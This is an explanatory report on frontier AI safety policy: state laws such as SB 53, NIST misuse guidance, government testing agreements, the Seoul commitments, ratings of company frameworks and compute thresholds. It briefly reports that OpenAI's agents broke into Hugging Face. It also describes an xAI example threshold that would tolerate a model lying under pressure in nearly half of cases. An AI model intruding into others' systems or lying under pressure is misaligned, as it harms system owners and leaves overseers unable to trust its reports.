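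New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Its author, Assemblymember Alex Bores, had wanted a stricter law, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 before she signed it in December 2025. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and it has the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as SB 1047. Audit requirements returned in 2026, when Illinois passed the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

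The lawmakers who wrote the three state laws have since asked for more than those laws require. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, which Senator Scott Wiener's office issued after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they urged leading companies to agree to slow development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. They wanted independent verification, but were again asking companies for a commitment.

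### Separate frameworks for compliance

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so breaking a promise in that framework carries a legal risk that breaking one in a voluntary policy does not. The developer can change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that wants to experiment with its safety policy, or promise more than the law requires, therefore has a reason to keep a separate document for the state.

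Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers the law's main subjects, including how Anthropic tests for catastrophic risks, protects model weights and responds to incidents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves a similar purpose.

SB 53 still affects voluntary policies such as the RSP, because it also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic can withdraw a promise in the RSP, as it did with its commitment to pause, without justifying the change to California, but it cannot knowingly tell the public that it is keeping a promise it has broken.

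## The US AI Safety Institute's guidance and testing agreements

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST after the 2023 executive order. The institute could publish guidance and sign agreements with willing companies, but it could not penalize anyone, unlike California, which can penalize a large developer that breaks its own published framework. Under the order, a different part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had the power to demand information from developers.

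Voluntary guidance could still have gained some legal weight. SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to consider applicable federal guidance, so the institute's advice might have come up in a California court if Newsom had signed the bill.

### The July 2024 draft

The institute's main guidance for frontier developers was NIST AI 800-1. The first version, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), contains seven objectives and 21 suggested practices. It covers only deliberate misuse by people, not the danger of a model copying itself or escaping control unprompted, which all three early frameworks addressed. But it covers sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images of real people, which those frameworks did not treat as catastrophic risks.

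Before training a model that might help an amateur obtain a dangerous pathogen, a company would write a "threat profile" describing the amateur, the abilities the model would need and the harm that could follow. It would estimate the model's abilities from those of similar existing models, and judge how much the model would add to the tools the amateur already has. The company would then decide how much risk to accept. If the possibility of someone stealing the weights pushed the risk above that limit, the company would change its plans or halt development.

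Once the model existed, the company could start with automated tests that needed few resources and move on to more demanding ones if the first tests didn't rule out the danger. Independent experts would then try to get around the safeguards. If they had less time or skill than a real attacker, the company would have to account for that, perhaps by making their task easier. The company would release the model only if the remaining risk was within its limit.

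Much of this would have been familiar to anyone who had read the early frameworks.

| Objective in the July draft | Suggested practices | Closest match in the early frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate misuse | Threat profiles, impact assessments, forecasts of capabilities | Lists of threats; Anthropic's forecasts |
| Plan for it | An unacceptable level of risk; a roadmap for safeguards | Capability thresholds with safeguards attached |
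| Prevent theft of the model | Security in proportion to risk; no development until the risk of theft is tolerable | Anthropic's pause; OpenAI's tighter security at "high" |
| Measure the risk | Capability tests and red-teaming | Regular evaluations; Anthropic's red-teaming at ASL-3 |
| Manage the risk before release | Safeguards that evidence supports; release only within the company's limit | OpenAI's rule against releasing models above "medium" |
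| Respond to misuse after release | Monitoring, incident plans, protection for staff and outside researchers who report problems, bounties | Anthropic's reporting channels and bug bounties; OpenAI's safety drills |
| Be transparent | Public reports, disclosure to independent recipients, incident reports | Model cards and system cards |

The institute went furthest beyond the companies' frameworks on outside scrutiny. It recommended that companies promise not to sue researchers who tested their models in good faith, and that they disclose their practices to independent people who were free to expose the companies' failings.

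### Which way the ideas flowed

The dates and endnotes both suggest that the U.S. AI Safety Institute borrowed from the companies. The institute cited the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic where it asked for a list of threat profiles. Its endnote on monitoring for misuse cites the policies that Meta, Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Inflection had published for the Bletchley Park summit, along with a separate safety update from OpenAI.

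OpenAI had also described its Preparedness Framework to NIST directly, in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*, submitted in February 2024. The response also described an experiment on biological threats. OpenAI randomly assigned half the participants, who included biology experts and students, to use only the internet and other non-AI sources, while the other half could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", too small for OpenAI to draw a firm conclusion.

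Drawing on the experiment, OpenAI advised NIST to measure a model's risk against what people could already do without it, consult specialists in the relevant field, and try hard to draw out everything the model could do. It also warned that good studies with human participants are expensive and suggested trying cheaper tests first. The July draft reflects all of this advice. But the institute cited academic work and a RAND study for the comparison with existing tools, so OpenAI was probably reinforcing a view that many specialists already held.

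The institute's influence on company frameworks is harder to find. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks seven months after the institute's July draft, so their staff could well have used it. But a resemblance would be weak evidence that they did, because the institute had drawn on earlier frameworks that the three companies could also read.

### What changed in January 2025

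The institute published a second draft on 15 January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. It lists five main updates: more detail on evaluations, new appendices on cyber risk and on chemical and biological risk, more emphasis on marginal risk, more attention to open models, and advice for other businesses in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores.

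Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what already exists. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry-supported nonprofit drawing on its member companies' expertise, noted that the July draft already compared models with other tools and asked the institute to adopt the term explicitly. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, made the same request. It also asked for guidance covering the whole supply chain and for fairer treatment of open models, whose developers can't withdraw them or monitor every use. The alliance later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, which is consistent with NIST's list. Outside industry, Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute, asked officials to affirm that their guidance should not discourage open releases without evidence of marginal risk.

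Measuring marginal risk makes sense for a single model, since there is little reason to restrict a chatbot for repeating what is in a library book. But the institute included existing AI models among the tools that developers should compare a new model with. If every company compares its new model with its competitors' latest models, each release may add only a little risk while the total keeps growing. Anthropic's first RSP avoided this problem by comparing models with search engines and textbooks.

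The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) also contains changes that NIST's list leaves out, and most of these changes made the guidance less demanding.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set a level of risk the company considers unacceptable | Match expected capabilities to safeguards |
| A release that is too risky | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
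| A model that no available safeguard can protect from misuse | Change the plan or don't develop the model | Change the plan and, if necessary, delay development |
| Red teams | Independent outside experts | Independence is one of several factors to consider |
| Disclosure of risk management | To independent recipients who can hold the company to account | To other developers, deployers and others in the supply chain, to advance safety science |

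The change to planning brought the guidance closer to the companies' frameworks. Matching a capability to a safeguard is the core of an if-then commitment, and a company can do it without estimating the probability of a disaster. The drawback is that the company no longer has to say how much risk would be too much, although the institute still advised it to consider its own risk tolerance. The January draft also kept the advice to adjust or halt development if the company learned of an increased risk of theft.

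It is unclear why the institute softened the rest. The AI Alliance had complained that the July draft assumed safety methods that did not exist yet. SIIA, a software trade association, wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" where it could not offer technical guidance. The institute partly met this request by adding a footnote acknowledging that the state of the science might make some objectives impossible to achieve fully. Politics may have mattered too, since the revised draft came out five days before President Trump took office and revoked the executive order it cited.

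### The August 2024 agreements

The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI while it was collecting comments on the July draft. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced them on 29 August. Under the agreements, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work with the companies on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with the UK AI Safety Institute.

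The announcement does not mention a minimum testing period, a duty to follow the institute's suggestions or a power to delay a release. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. The companies therefore still decided whether and when to release a model.

Both signatories already had safety frameworks, so the agreements did not cover the large developers that had none. OpenAI's agreement put into practice an earlier promise in its Preparedness Framework to give governments access for testing. NIST also said the tests built on the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, which had included outside red-teaming.

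The timing could suggest that OpenAI signed to strengthen its case against California's AI bill, SB 1047. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) pointed out that the state's legislators were about to vote on the bill. Eight days before that report, OpenAI had argued against the bill by pointing to federal agencies' expertise, and it could now cite an agreement with one of them. But Anthropic signed too, and it had leaned toward supporting the bill, so a company could want federal testing without opposing SB 1047.

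### The first joint tests and the text of the frameworks

The U.S. AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024 and their second, of OpenAI's o1, in December. In January 2025 the U.S. institute cited both in its new appendix on chemical and biological misuse, so testing under the agreements was already informing its guidance for the whole industry.

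Another new appendix describes kinds of test evaluators could use. The simplest are written questions with known answers. In a "capture the flag" challenge, a model might run code on one computer to try to break into another. In an "uplift study", people attempt a task with a model's help. For example, novices might try to fix a laboratory procedure. Evaluators can't safely ask anyone to make a weapon, so they often use a harmless task that needs similar skills, or one that is clearly easier. A model that fails the easier task probably can't do the dangerous one, but if it succeeds, evaluators learn much less and need a harder test.

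Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside audits in their 2023 frameworks, before the institute had tested anything. The August 2024 agreements cannot have shaped those promises or Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024. Version 2 of Anthropic's RSP came out after the agreements, but it added a yearly outside review of whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures, rather than outside testing of what its models can do.

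The institute did not ask the companies to give up control of their release decisions. No practice in either draft made a release depend on a government test, and even the stricter July version left each company to set its own limit on risk.

### The new name and Executive Order 14409

In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent broader shift in federal policy, from the safety concerns of Biden's order toward security concerns such as cyberattacks. It also points out that the 2024 agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for the public to see how the testing was done.

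Early access to models became a national priority again in 2026 because of the damage new models could do to computer networks. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) attributes much of the change to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with powerful cyber capabilities. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine their most capable models before sharing them with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier version proposed 90 days. The White House postponed the signing after industry raised concerns about overregulation, and the final text explicitly rules out licensing and preclearance.

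The order covers fewer dangers than the 2024 agreements, under which NIST had planned research across a range of risk areas. It selects models only by their cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, and the National Security Agency would then decide which models to cover. NIST, the companies' main partner in 2024, became one of several agencies involved.

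The government was in effect setting its own capability threshold. But because the benchmarking is classified, a company would have trouble writing that threshold into a public safety framework or showing outsiders that the company's threshold was as strict.

Participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warned that the arrangement could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short. Companies that take part may get closer help with security but may also face more probing questions about their training data and red-teaming results.

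Despite the ban on licensing, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service, which suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. A developer deciding whether to submit a model for voluntary review has to consider that officials might respond to their findings with an order.

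## The Seoul commitments and the deadline of the Paris summit

The US AI Safety Institute's agreements of August 2024 covered only Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had safety frameworks. Three months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Gulf and East Asia had each promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit. Four more companies joined later. By comparison, Britain had asked seven companies for their safety policies in 2023. The next summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, which gave the original sixteen a little under nine months.

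### What the companies agreed to

The UK government published the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Under them, a company sets thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. The company explains how it chose the thresholds and gives specific examples of intolerable situations. It also sets out how it will find safeguards that keep risks below the thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches one. If safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

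Making a release depend on a test result was a large step, because none of the White House commitments of 2023 had done so. The companies also promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, keep investing in safety methods, assign responsibilities internally, report publicly on all this, and explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved.

The commitments specified the parts of a framework but let each company decide the contents. They named no severe risks, so a company could leave out biological weapons or loss of control, and they set no testing intervals. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times, including where companies promise to test during training and to consult their governments about thresholds. A company could define a threshold by its safeguards or by the setting in which people use the model, instead of by what the model can do. The one firm condition was that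 "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

On the summit's last day, 27 countries and the EU said they would work toward shared risk thresholds and aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, according to Freshfields. Shared thresholds would have filled the biggest gap in the companies' commitments. But *AI Risk Thresholds*, a policy brief by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, still recommended in its proposals for Paris that governments take the first steps. The companies therefore had to choose their own thresholds.

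### Who published, and when

| Timing | Company | First framework |
|---|---|---|
| Before Seoul | Anthropic | 19 September 2023 |
| Before Seoul | OpenAI | December 2023 |
| Before Seoul | Google | 17 May 2024; revised 4 February 2025 |
| Between the summits | Magic* | By July 2024 |
| Between the summits | Naver | 2024 |
| Around the Paris summit | Meta | 3 February 2025 |
| Around the Paris summit | G42 | February 2025 |
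| Around the Paris summit | Microsoft | February 2025 |
| Around the Paris summit | Amazon | February 2025 |
| Around the Paris summit | Cohere | February 2025; announced on the 11th |
| Around the Paris summit | xAI | February 2025, as a draft |
| Around the Paris summit or soon after | NVIDIA* | By March 2025 |
| No framework for severe risks | 01.AI*, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax*, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None |

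*Joined after May 2024.

Most of these dates come from the companies' own documents and announcements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives only the year for Naver. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) gives the exact date for Meta, and DevX reproduced Google DeepMind's post announcing its revision. METR lists G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, between Meta and Cohere.

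Thirteen of the original sixteen signatories had no framework when they signed. Naver published one in 2024, six more companies did so in February 2025, and the other six have never published one. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with frameworks.

Some of the February documents came very close to the deadline or may have missed it. Amazon's file name contains "final" followed by what looks like the date 9 February, the day before the summit opened. Cohere (2025) announced its framework on the summit's last day. The file name of the draft on xAI's website includes the date 20 February, nine days after the summit closed, although this copy may have replaced an earlier upload.

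The number of companies that broke the promise depends on whether IBM and Samsung are counted. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework and mentions these two separately, because IBM summarized its existing AI governance and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having broken the commitment. The stricter count seems right, since the companies promised a framework about severe risks.

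None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, but neither has Mistral, the best-known AI company in France, the summit's host. 01.AI and MiniMax have some excuse for missing the deadline, because they signed later and the UK government added them to its official list only on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit.

NVIDIA published *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) even though the company said it was not developing any frontier models, the only models the commitments cover. The document describes NVIDIA's existing process for assessing product risks and explains how it could apply to a frontier model. Staff score each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying ratings for its likelihood, its severity and how hard it is to observe. A frontier model would go into the highest of five risk categories, so an independent committee would have to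 approve a detailed assessment of it. The document does not set a threshold for intolerable risk, which the commitments required.

### Help for the companies that had not started

In November 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, held an invitation-only conference near San Francisco for about 100 people from the signatories and from research groups. Companies could present drafts of their frameworks and ask for comments. AISI also used the call for submissions in *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024) to ask what difficulties companies without a framework faced and what resources would help them.

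Less than twelve weeks before the deadline, the organizers also asked some very basic questions, including who should set thresholds and why, and whether thresholds should depend only on a model's capabilities. A company that waited for agreed answers would have had nothing to publish in February.

The British institute's written guidance came later still, on 5 February 2025. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) summarized what companies, governments and researchers then thought a good framework should contain. Its 38 pages cover emerging practices in finding and assessing risks, reducing them, and governance, but do not grade any company. Meta had published its framework two days earlier, and the others had less than a week left before the Paris summit, so the paper was more useful for revising frameworks than for writing the first versions.

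Companies that wrote their frameworks later could learn from those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Microsoft's looks a lot like OpenAI's. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) rates each dangerous capability from "low" to "critical", both before and after safeguards, and allows the release only of models rated "low" or "medium" after safeguards. Microsoft added a simpler first stage, in which it tests its most advanced models for general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. A model that does unusually well then gets more intensive tests for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. Microsoft also promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce.

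Meta started from the disasters it wanted to prevent, such as an AI system breaking into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. It worked out which scenarios could lead to each disaster and set its thresholds by how much a model would contribute to those scenarios. Meta would stop developing a model that reached the "critical" threshold if it could not reduce the risk.

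In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy objected that Meta covered only deliberate misuse and defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely" enable a scenario. Meta could therefore argue that its model did not uniquely enable an attack if a competitor's model already did. The US institute's advice on marginal risk had the same weakness.

### Two late documents beside the commitments' own list

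xAI's draft is eight pages long and Amazon's framework five, not counting its appendix. They show different ways of falling short of the Seoul text.

| What the companies promised at Seoul | xAI's draft | Amazon's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training | "Intends" to run listed tests on future models before public release | Tests during training, before deployment and before major updates |
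| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Placeholders such as "X%", with examples | One threshold each for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research |
| Explain how it will reduce risks | Safeguards it "may potentially utilize" | Current safeguards, not matched to particular thresholds |
| Neither develop nor deploy if it cannot keep risks below the thresholds | Release possible above a threshold if benefits outweigh risks | No deployment; nothing on halting development |
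| Keep improving its methods | New version within three months | Review at least once a year |
| Assign responsibilities | "Intends" to name a person responsible for each risk | Senior leaders review results and approve safeguards |
| Report publicly | A list of things it "may publish" | Safety test information with each frontier launch |
| Explain the role of outsiders | Outside testers; possibly unredacted documents for agencies | Outside testers; thanks METR for feedback |

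xAI (2025) postponed more. The draft applied only to models "not currently in development", so it covered nothing that the company was selling or building. xAI wrote that its plans for testing and reducing the risk of loss of control were "not yet fully developed". It also left the numbers for a later version, although it offered examples.

Those examples were surprisingly strict. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, the example limit was 65 percent, and xAI noted that GPT-4 scored 82.2 percent. On all six tests of potential misuse, the example limit was lower than a score that human experts or existing models had already achieved. xAI apparently meant the limits to apply to a model with its safeguards switched on, which could stay below them by refusing to answer. The draft also defined catastrophe more broadly than the first frameworks did, setting the threshold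 at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage.

xAI's example for honesty was much looser. It used a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie, and it would have let the model lie in just under half the cases.

A company that writes "X%" has not set a threshold, so nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. xAI also wrote that it might release a model that exceeded a limit if the benefits outweighed the risks, for instance because the model would help defenders against cyberattacks more than attackers. This policy may well be sensible, but it conflicts with the Seoul commitments xAI signed, which allow deployment only if the remaining risk is below the threshold.

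Amazon made a much firmer commitment. Its staff would test each frontier model's full capabilities, then test the safeguards separately, and Amazon would not deploy the model until the safeguards were good enough. But the thresholds are high. A model crosses the weapons threshold only if it would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, and Amazon set no lower threshold requiring partial safeguards.

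Amazon also did not promise to stop development, and this omission matters most for its threshold on automated research. A model crosses that threshold when it can fully replace human researchers in building models that pose severe risks. Such a model would do its research inside the company, so it could be dangerous well before any customer had access to it. Amazon promised tighter security for a model at this level, but its main commitment was about deployment.

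Both companies could reply that the Seoul commitments allowed for a short first version. Under the commitments, a company's approach "may evolve" with the science, and the company need only explain the changes publicly. OpenAI had called its own first framework a beta, and Google DeepMind's first version left safeguards to be chosen case by case. Because the tests were so immature, a company that committed to exact numbers in February 2025 might have regretted it by the summer.

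This defense is reasonable for Amazon's short framework and for Microsoft, which warned that it expected to revise its framework significantly. It is much weaker for xAI, because the commitments let companies change their thresholds later but required them to have some by the deadline. Nine months was also not especially short. Anthropic's leaders had written the RSP in months, without three earlier frameworks to read.

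### What the ratings found

In its December 2025 review, METR checked all twelve frameworks for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights, and conditions for halting development, but recorded only whether each was present. Stelling and colleagues graded the same twelve frameworks on criteria from risk management in older industries.

| Company | First framework | Elements found by METR, of nine | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
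|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2023 | 9 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2024 | 9 | 20% |
| Magic | 2024 | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 2024 | 5 | 10% |
| G42 | 2025 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 2025 | 9 | 21% |
| Microsoft | 2025 | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 2025 | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 2025 | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 2025 | 5 | 16% |
| Cohere | 2025 | 4 | 8% |

Haste was probably not the main problem, because the seven companies that published in 2025 had a median score of 18 percent, only slightly below the 20 percent of the five that published earlier. Three of the seven had all nine elements, while Magic and Naver, two of the earlier five, did not. The comparison also favors the early companies, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had revised their frameworks before they were rated. Those revisions may explain part of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead over the other companies.

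A better explanation for the weakest documents is that some companies did not think the exercise applied to them. Cohere sells AI to businesses, and Cohere (2025) described its framework as a way to build secure products for them. According to METR, the framework covers risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and insecure code, and it has no capability thresholds or conditions for halting anything. Cohere explicitly set aside radiological and nuclear risks and self-replication because it considered research into their likelihood too immature.

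Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Firm commitments such as "we will" scored higher than tentative ones such as "we may consider".

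Explicit wording scores well under this method, which leads to some odd results. Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind, partly because it published its threat scenarios and made more detailed promises about monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. xAI tied with Anthropic at 21 percent on risk analysis but came last on risk treatment, with 5 percent. The marks also depend on whether a process exists, not on how good it is, so a company could define a threshold clearly, set it far too high, and still score well.

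Six companies have every element on METR's list, but their scores in the other column range from 18 to 34 percent. The Seoul commitments specified the parts of a framework, and most companies that published one included most of those parts. They were much less likely to include enough detail for an outsider to predict what the company would do.

### What happened in Paris

The British had planned these summits partly so that companies could present and improve their frameworks. But France renamed the Paris event the AI Action Summit, and its special envoy for AI, Anne Bouverot, said she wanted concrete actions instead of more voluntary commitments. Much of the resulting action was investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in private money for AI in France, and the European Commission's president announced a €200 billion fund.

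Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended the summit, described it in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defense and security think tank. Companies presented their safety frameworks away from the official venue, at sessions that participants had hurriedly organized in hotels around the city. A speaker in the opening address told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. On the second day, Vice President JD Vance said, "I am not here to talk about AI safety", and attacked burdensome regulation. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.

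Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing as a disappointed member of the AI safety community, admits that he had misjudged how fast politics were changing. Meta seems to have judged this better. In *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), published a week before Vance's speech, Meta tied its framework to its Seoul promise but also presented open-source AI as essential to American leadership and national security.

The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline, and the summit did not add one. The summit gave companies that had published frameworks no official platform and did not officially question the others about why they had not. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute thought the summit's emphasis on AI's benefits put the future of the commitments in doubt. No signatory is known to have published a first framework since March 2025.

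### Revisions since the deadline

Several companies that published late have since expanded their frameworks. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which succeeded its 2025 document, covers loss of control in addition to cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. This fills one of the gaps that the Center for AI Policy had pointed out. Microsoft issued a new version in February 2026, a year after the first, and again wrote that it expected to revise the framework significantly.

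xAI missed its own deadline as well. It had promised a new version within three months and published one in August 2025, after about six. According to Stelling and colleagues, it had removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, would have exceeded the draft's example thresholds for cyber capabilities. They also criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a report on its test results, though the draft had only listed such results among the things that xAI "may publish".

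xAI also weakened other promises. In the draft, it wrote that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, and that it would temporarily shut down a system if running it made a catastrophe materially more likely. In the August version, as METR quotes it, xAI "may notify" the authorities if it decides this is warranted, and it may shut the system down.

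xAI's next two versions followed the law more closely. On 31 December 2025, the day before California's SB 53 took effect, xAI issued a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which is nearly the law's own name for the document it requires. xAI revised it in June 2026 using terms from the safety chapter of the EU code of practice, which the company had signed.

At Seoul, the companies promised to explain publicly any change in their approach. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that without a record of changes, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had weakened a commitment or corrected a mistake. SB 53 has since required large developers by law to explain material changes.

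## Compute thresholds in rules and capability thresholds in frameworks

At Seoul, the companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk but could choose what to measure. Most of those that set thresholds based them on dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers writing rules for the same models began with the amount of computation used in a training run. That amount is only loosely related to danger, but anyone with the right records can calculate it.

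### The legal thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | Operations counted | Other conditions | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Integer or floating-point | None in practice | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | More than 10²⁵ | Floating-point | A developer can contest the result | European Commission |
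| California's SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | More than 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point | Computing cost above $100 million | A state agency, from 2027, but not the cost |

The White House and California both counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not have escaped either rule by switching its chips to integer arithmetic.

In the EU, a developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception. By contrast, a model's abilities did not affect whether SB 1047 covered it.

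### Adding up a training run

A common approximation for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

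6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is almost four times the EU threshold and less than 40% of the American ones. To reach 10²⁶, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens. With about 4 trillion, the model would have stayed just below the EU threshold.

A developer chooses both numbers before it starts, and the EU AI Act depends on this. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, and the Act's recitals note that companies allocate computing resources in advance. A start-up below the threshold can do the multiplication in a minute and learn that it has no extra duties. If the law had required proof that its model could not help anyone make a weapon, the start-up might have needed months and a team of biologists.

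SB 1047's cost condition was a second protection for small firms, but it would also have exempted larger and larger runs as computing got cheaper. Suppose a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second rents for $2 an hour. A run of slightly more than 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, so the bill covers it. If the price falls to $1.40 an hour, the same run costs $97 million and the bill no longer applies.

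### Capability thresholds with compute as a timer

Companies can test a model's capabilities directly, and a capability threshold doesn't go out of date when training takes less compute. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is just as dangerous if its developer needed only a tenth of the usual compute.

In its first RSP, Anthropic defined one of these thresholds numerically: a model showed early signs of autonomous replication if it succeeded on half of a listed set of tasks overall. Anthropic also counted abilities that further training could bring out for less than 1 percent of the original training cost, so a model's trained refusals could not keep it below a threshold.

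Anthropic timed its tests by effective compute, which adjusts for better methods. If a new model uses 10²⁵ operations, the same as last year's model, but last year's methods would have needed 4 × 10²⁵ to match its performance, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵. That is four times the effective compute of last year's model, so a test is due.

Anthropic's testing interval was a fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI's was a twofold increase or a major algorithmic breakthrough. In the full text of its first framework, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, but it did not firmly promise to do so. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, these compute intervals would trigger six tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

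Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer means that a test should trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. The worst case is a model that only just misses the trigger:

1. Call the dangerous level D. The test triggers at D/6.
2. A model slightly below D/6 shows no warning signs, and training continues.
3. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, at 4 × D/6, or two-thirds of D.
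4. The remaining margin is 6/4, or 1.5. Effective compute can grow by another 50 percent before the model becomes dangerous.

Anthropic wanted that margin so that training could continue while its staff ran the tests. If a training run adds compute at a steady rate and reaches the second test on day 60, it will reach D on day 90, which leaves 30 days for testing. With the same buffer, OpenAI's twofold interval would give a margin of 3. Google DeepMind's sixfold interval would give a margin of 1, which would leave no time for testing. Google DeepMind would therefore have needed a wider buffer than Anthropic's, but it promised an "adequate" one without giving a size.

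The calculation is more precise than the science supports. Nobody could measure D in 2023, so nobody could confirm that a test was triggered at one-sixth of it. Anthropic said it "aimed" for the sixfold buffer and expected that higher safety levels might require a test at every doubling. The calculation assumes that dangerous abilities grow smoothly with effective compute. If one appeared suddenly between two tests, the buffer would not help.

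Little here suggests that the rules and the frameworks copied each other. The three legal thresholds are fixed totals of raw compute, while the frameworks' timers count from the last model a company tested and adjust for better methods. Compute appears in both because they share a source. A 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues showed that language models' predictions improve in a regular way as compute increases, and it popularized the formula with the six in it. Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic, whose first RSP links to the paper.

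### Strong models below the threshold

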